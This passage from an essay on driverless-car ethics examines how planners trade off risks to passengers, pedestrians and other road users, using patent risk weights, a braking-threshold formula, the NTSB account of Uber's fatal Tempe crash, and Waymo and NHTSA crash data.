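A planner trained without any risk cost did far worse, with risks of 0.082 for the car and 0.398 for others. Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting other people also makes the car safer. That was true at the two stricter limits, but at the loosest one the selfish version had the lower risk for the car. The results also varied widely, so these differences are uncertain. The training also estimated risks to pedestrians and cyclists from the paths they actually took, with some random error added, and no car on the road has that information.

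Li and Okhrin published their formulas and code, so anyone can inspect what this planner was rewarded for. Apart from the risk cost, it lost 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for leaving the road. The penalty for leaving the road is therefore the same as for hitting a pedestrian, a choice that ought to be justified.

The trade-offs the network learned are harder to inspect because no line of code contains them. An investigator would have to run the planner through many versions of a scene, perhaps moving a cyclist a few centimetres each time, and record when the car gave the cyclist more room.

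*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes a planner that relies even more on what a network has learned, using a model trained on images and text to help judge danger. In one test, the researchers retrained it and two other planners with no penalty for hitting pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. DriveVLM-RL protected these road users best. One of the other two drove ahead largely regardless of them, and the second, whose instructions described car accidents, hit them about 608 times during training.

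That is useful as a backup if the designer forgets a penalty. But the weight given to a cyclist then depends on associations the model learned from its training data, and nobody chose that weight or can look it up.

### What companies have disclosed

Two Google patents partly show how a company might make these trade-offs. In one that Goodall describes, the car is waiting behind a truck that hides the traffic light. It can move into the left lane for a better view, but this carries risks, and the patent lists a magnitude and a probability for each. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, for a penalty of 1. Being hit from behind by another vehicle has a magnitude of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03%, for a penalty of 3.

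The same list gives a penalty of 50 for interfering with a planned right turn. At those values, the car would accept up to a 1-in-2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian to avoid that inconvenience. Goodall stresses that the figures are examples and may not match those in any real car. Still, they show why publishing such figures would be useful, because anyone can see from the list that the turn counts for too much.

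The patents date from 2014 and 2015, so they don't show what weights companies use now. After American regulators dropped their request that developers consider ethics, Goodall (2017), in *Risk Management*, predicted that any specific ethical standards would come from the industry.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

A small error in estimating severity can change the planner's choice. In the two-trajectory example, the pedestrian's severity was 0.5. If it is actually 0.6, her risk is 0.012 under A and 0.0048 under B. Adding the passenger's risk of 0.007 brings B's total to 0.0118, which is less than A's 0.012, so the planner that minimises total risk now chooses B. The choice changes at a severity of about 0.58.

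Crash data can't make the estimate that precise for an individual. Goodall cites research in which a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die in a crash as a 20-year-old. Geisslinger and colleagues leave age out of their planner, in line with the legal limits on weighting people by personal characteristics. They also decline to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong injury. Their scale measures the chance of an injury that is at least serious, so a crash that would probably be fatal can score the same as one that would probably cause a serious but survivable injury.

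The probabilities may be even less reliable. Tolksdorf and colleagues predicted other road users' movements with the same network that Geisslinger and colleagues used, and found that its predictions were often physically impossible and overconfident. They replaced those with a simpler forecast. If a planner assigns too high a probability to a pedestrian staying on the kerb, it will underestimate her risk under every rule in the table.

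A designer can deal with some of this by varying the estimates within their likely error and checking whether the choice changes. Here it changes between severities of 0.5 and 0.6. In such cases the car could slow down, which would make hitting her less likely and less severe, and would delay the passenger by a few seconds.

### Mass, helmets and the careful road user

The second Google patent describes a driverless car in the middle lane of a freeway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To maximise overall safety, the driverless car moves away from the truck and towards the small car. Goodall points out that over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, although none of them had agreed to this change in risk.

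The formula for speed change shows why a planner would do this. Suppose the driverless car weighs 1,500 kg, the truck 15,000 kg and the small car 1,000 kg, and any collision has a closing speed of 20 km/h. Hitting the truck changes the driverless car's speed by 18 km/h and the truck's by 2 km/h. Hitting the small car changes the driverless car's speed by 8 km/h and the small car's by 12 km/h. The changes add up to 20 km/h either way, but injuries usually rise faster than the speed change, so hitting the small car causes less total harm because it splits the change more evenly. It also shifts most of the harm to the small car's driver, who poses the least danger to everyone else.

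Following distance can have the same effect. If the car leaves more room behind heavy vehicles because they do more damage, more of its crashes will be with small, cheap cars, whose owners may be poorer. Goodall thinks the designer has to justify such a policy, though it isn't necessarily wrong. He borrows questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, including whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it and whether the decision-maker benefits from exposing them.

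The software should still account for mass, because it is part of the reason a pedestrian needs more protection than a driver. The designer could use it to decide how much room someone needs, but not to justify moving closer to one driver for the sake of another. In the freeway example, the car would then stay in the middle of its lane or drop back until it had more space. Geisslinger and colleagues go further and assign heavier vehicles some responsibility for the danger they create, which makes their occupants' risk count slightly less.

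In Goodall's example, the planner puts a motorcyclist with a helmet at greater risk because it predicts that he would survive a crash that would kill a rider without one. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* describes the same problem for a vehicle with a better safety rating. A planner can avoid this for motorcyclists by calculating crash severity as if none of them wore helmets. It then gives both riders the same room, and the rider with the helmet keeps its full benefit if the car hits him. The drawback is that the car will sometimes hit the rider who is more likely to die.

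## Needless braking and the record of real crashes

A driverless car constantly has to decide whether to brake for something that may not be a hazard, but it rarely has to choose which of two people to harm. A shape at the kerb could be a child about to run out, or a bin bag moving in the wind. Braking delays the passenger and may surprise the driver behind, while carrying on may kill a child. This is the everyday form of the proportionality problem, in which the car must weigh a small disadvantage against an improbable but serious harm.

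### How likely a hazard has to be

Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, F the cost of a needless stop, and H the net harm that a needed stop avoids. Braking gains H with probability p and loses F with probability 1 − p, so the car should brake if

p × H > (1 − p) × F,

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + H).

If F is 1 and H is 999, the car should brake whenever the chance of a real hazard is above 1 in 1,000. If H were ten times as large, the threshold would be about 1 in 10,000. Risk thresholds in moral theory usually stay fixed, but this one falls as H rises.

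Real hazards are rare, so most alarms are false even if the detector is good. Suppose there is a real hazard in 1 of every 10,000 cases. The detector catches 99% of real hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases. In a million cases, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazard | 99 | 1 |
| No hazard | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only about 1% of the alarms are real, but that is ten times the threshold, so under the rule the car should brake every time. The needless stops cause 9,999 units of harm in total, and the needed ones avoid almost 99,000. With this detector, ignoring alarms makes sense only if real hazards are rarer than about 1 in 99,000 cases.

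F also depends on the traffic. If a truck is close behind during a needless emergency stop, F might be 50 instead of 1. The threshold for braking hard then rises to almost 5%, so an alarm with a 1% chance of being real no longer justifies it.

The car can also slow down gently. Suppose this does 0.05 units of harm if it is needless and prevents 400 units if it is needed. On a clear road, the best policy is then to carry on when the chance that slowing is needed is below about 1 in 8,000, slow gently when it is between that and about 1 in 630, and brake hard when it is higher. A car that could only brake hard or carry on would have to ignore many risks that justify slowing gently.

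Realistic prices give a far lower threshold than 1 in 1,000. Suppose a needless stop delays the passenger by 15 seconds, worth about 8 cents at 20 dollars an hour, and has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a 50,000-dollar injury to someone in the car behind. F is then about 58 cents. If a needed stop spares a pedestrian a 10% chance of death, H is a million dollars at 10 million dollars a life, so the threshold is about 1 in 1.7 million. Even when the detector raises no alarm, the chance that it has missed a hazard is about 1 in a million, which is above the threshold. Under the rule, the car therefore always stops and, like the delivery robot that never leaves its garage, never completes a trip.

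F rises as needless stops become more frequent. One needless stop costs a few cents, but a car that stopped for everything would never arrive, and its passengers would go back to driving themselves. The designer therefore has to compare whole policies, counting the needless stops per trip and the people hit under each. She also has to consider who is affected. Needless stops burden the passenger and the people in the car behind, while needed stops benefit the pedestrian, so setting the ratio of F to H means trading off the interests of different people.

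### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph, with an operator at the wheel who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had detected. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

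| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
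| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally encountered people doing this.

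The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The operator got no warning when this delay began. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid hitting the pedestrian, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gradually and hit her at 39 mph.

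Braking at once would have made a large difference. On a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, a car that braked as hard as its software allowed from the moment it recognised the emergency would have hit her at about 18 mph. If the brakes had taken half a second to respond, it would have hit her at about 31 mph.

Under the braking rule, Uber had in effect set H at zero for every crash that the car could soften but not prevent. The threshold is then F divided by F, or 1, so the car would not brake hard even if there was certainly a person in front of it. The one-second delay is easier to defend, because a false alarm may clear up in that time. But at 43 mph the car travels about 19 metres in a second, so the delay used up most of the remaining distance.

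Uber was relying on the operator to act during the delay, but she was streaming a video on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but criticised Uber for combining this with a policy of not braking for an unavoidable crash, which removed a layer of protection.

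Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. When Thatcham Research, a British test centre, re-created the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Uber later kept Volvo's system on, phased out the delay and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it.

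Nothing in the timeline suggests that protecting the pedestrian would have meant sacrificing the operator. Uber gave up that protection in its design to avoid needless braking.

### Investigations and tests

Needless braking can also injure people. Claims Journal (2019) reported that more than 840 Nissan Rogue drivers had complained about emergency braking with nothing ahead, along with reports of 14 crashes and five injuries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, investigated, and it opened a similar inquiry into Honda in 2024. According to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem*, the regulator has since upgraded the Honda inquiry because of crashes with injuries.

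A much larger investigation, covering 695,000 Teslas, ended without any action against the manufacturer. Drivers had complained that their cars slowed suddenly while cruise control or self-driving features were on. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports a typical loss of speed of 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds. After removing duplicates, the regulator counted about 25,900 reports, or roughly one for every 27 cars, but identified no collisions. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and the cars stayed in their lanes. New reports fell to 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

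NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said that closing it did not mean the cars had no defect. The result is less reassuring for a driverless taxi, which has no driver to press the accelerator. The complaint figures are also a poor estimate of how often false alarms occur, because complaints rose when the problem was in the news.

American rules now cover both failure to brake and needless braking. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) confirms that all new light vehicles must have automatic emergency braking, including braking for pedestrians. 4activeSystems, which sells test equipment, says in its *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* that most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply. The overview lists three kinds of test with a vehicle ahead, three with a pedestrian and two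 for false alarms.

In one of the false-alarm tests, the car drives over a steel trench plate, which road crews use to cover holes. In the other, it passes between two vehicles that are outside its path. These tests are sensible because a large metal object near the car's path can look like an obstacle without being one.

Passing the tests reveals little about how often the car will brake needlessly in traffic. To be 95% confident that a car's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 varied trials with no false alarms. The tests can catch a crude fault, but regulators would have to collect data from cars in everyday use to estimate the false-alarm rate.

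### What the robotaxi data show

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes the largest set of figures. By its own count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026. The company compares its injury crashes with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

| Injury crashes, company figures | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
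|---|---|---|
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

The figures for human drivers are estimates. Waymo raises them to allow for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, and adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It acknowledges that no perfect comparison is available.

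*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the general result. The researchers read the narratives in federal crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The researchers still relied on Waymo for the mileage.

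Their data are much less conclusive about pedestrians, because only one of the 64 Waymo crashes involved a pedestrian. Waymo's estimated rate of pedestrian crashes is 76% below that of human drivers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 97% lower to 69% higher. Waymo's newer figures cover more than five times the distance and show a clearer reduction, but they come from the company itself.

If robotaxis often braked for nothing, other drivers should hit them from behind more often than they hit human drivers. Teoh and colleagues counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and two in which a Waymo hit the vehicle ahead. Waymos were hit from behind at a rate 40% lower than human drivers were, though the interval around that estimate just includes no difference. So the data show no sign that needless braking has made rear-end crashes more common than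 they are with human drivers. Needless braking might still have caused some of the 13, and a robotaxi that braked only when necessary might be hit even less often.

In another preprint, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) considers whether abrupt braking explains the pattern. Robotaxis were no more likely than human-driven cars to be standing still in rear-end crashes (52% against 65%), so Jang concludes that the data do not show that abrupt braking is responsible. That is weak evidence, because a car hit while braking hard is often still moving.

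A car that swerved into a wall to spare a pedestrian, as in the tunnel case, would normally be counted as a single-vehicle crash. Waymo reports two such injury crashes, and none in which an airbag inflated, against an expected 54. Using data that include other companies, Jang found that single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for robotaxis than for human drivers. If these cars ever sacrifice a passenger to save someone outside, they do so very rarely.

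In many driverless-car crashes, there is no passenger to sacrifice. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes they studied were empty, and Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. When an empty car has to hit either a child or a wall, and nobody else is in danger, it should hit the wall. A company that used the same manoeuvre whether or not anyone was on board would be endangering the child to protect its property.

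### Looking for a choice between passenger and pedestrian

The real crash most like a philosopher's example happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation, noting that it was drop-off time, with other children and several double-parked vehicles nearby. According to the NTSB, the car was travelling at 17 mph, braked, hit the child near its front right headlight and stopped in its lane. The child had minor injuries.

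Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Based on its own model, Waymo says a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the human-driven car would have hit the child with more than five times the energy. But the comparison assumes that the human driver would have started in the same situation. A careful driver might already have been going slower past double-parked cars at a school, so the investigators also need to examine what the robotaxi did before it detected the child.

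In October 2026, a Tesla killed a 71-year-old man who was walking across a freeway in Vallejo, California, at night. The Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026) reports that the driver said the car was in its self-driving mode. Police say a video shows the car travelling at about 70 mph, braking and veering left before it hit him. Veering at that speed could have endangered the driver, so this crash comes closer to the dilemma than the one in Santa Monica. But the report does not establish whether the software or the driver steered, or whether the danger to the driver affected the decision.

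In other cases, a human driver hit the pedestrian first. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports Waymo's account that a car struck a pedestrian in Los Angeles and then swerved into a robotaxi in the opposite lane. In Dallas the following month, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A robotaxi probably has little choice in such a crash.

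None of these accounts documents a car choosing between its passenger and a pedestrian. That is limited evidence about whether such choices occur, because crash reports mainly describe what a vehicle did, and a dilemma also depends on what else it could have done. To identify a dilemma, an investigator would need the trajectories that the planning software rejected and their scores.

Waymo's figures do allow a rough estimate of how common the dilemma could be. Its cars had nine injury crashes that involved a pedestrian or no other vehicle, or about one for every 30 million miles. At that rate, a national fleet driving three trillion miles a year, roughly what Americans drive now, would have 100,000 such crashes annually. Most would surely resemble the one in Santa Monica, where the car simply braked. If one in a thousand were a real dilemma, there would be 100 a year. (The estimate leaves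 out cars that swerve into another vehicle, and dilemmas that end without an injury.)

### Whether rarity makes the dilemma unimportant

In a 2018 article for the Brookings Institution, Heather Roff calls the focus on trolley cases a folly, partly because it misrepresents how driverless cars make decisions under uncertainty. Julian De Freitas and colleagues argue in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020) that real dilemmas would be very rare, and that a car would have trouble both recognising one and acting on it.

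When real dilemmas are very rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. If a real dilemma occurs once in a billion situations and a detector wrongly reports one once in a million, about a thousand reports will be false for every real one. Cars that swerved into a wall at each report would needlessly injure or kill many passengers.

The braking rule can be adapted to show how sure a car should be that someone is in its path before it swerves. In the earlier example, swerving replaced a 90% risk of death for someone outside with a 50% risk for the passenger. If the person outside might not be there, F is 0.5 deaths and H is 0.4, so the car should swerve only if it is more than 56% sure that the person is there. In the original tunnel case, one person dies either way, so H is zero and the threshold is 100%. A car that counted both lives equally would therefore stay on course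 if it had any doubt that the child was real, which is a better argument for braking in the tunnel than the rarity of tunnel cases.

The reply to the rarity objection is that braking, like Goodall's lane positions, divides risk among people in ordinary traffic. Suppose a fleet receives 10 million faint alarms a year, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of being a person the car will hit unless it brakes. If the cars ignore these alarms, they hit about 100 people. If they brake hard for each one, and each stop has a 1-in-500,000 chance of injuring someone in the vehicle behind, they injure about 20 people instead. The braking threshold therefore determines which group is hurt, even though no car in the fleet faces anything like the tunnel case.

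Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how an everyday decision can put a child at risk. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, whether or not they can see a child. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Waymo had recalled its software in 2025 because cars could slow or stop for a bus and then pass it. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. In Austin, Texas, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

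The school bus rule means a car does not have to calculate whether each stop is worthwhile. Most stops for a bus may be needless, but each takes less than a minute, and the children are hard to see and predict. Letting the car decide when the road is clear would save its passengers a little time but put children at risk when it makes a mistake.

Roff and De Freitas therefore argue persuasively against giving a car a special program for dilemmas, because the car would mostly run it by mistake. Their objection is much weaker against asking how a company weighs a passenger's delay against a pedestrian's safety, because the car makes that trade-off on every trip. Crash statistics only partly answer that question, because they count the people a car hit but not the times it braked needlessly. Nobody outside the company can therefore work out from them where it set the threshold for braking.
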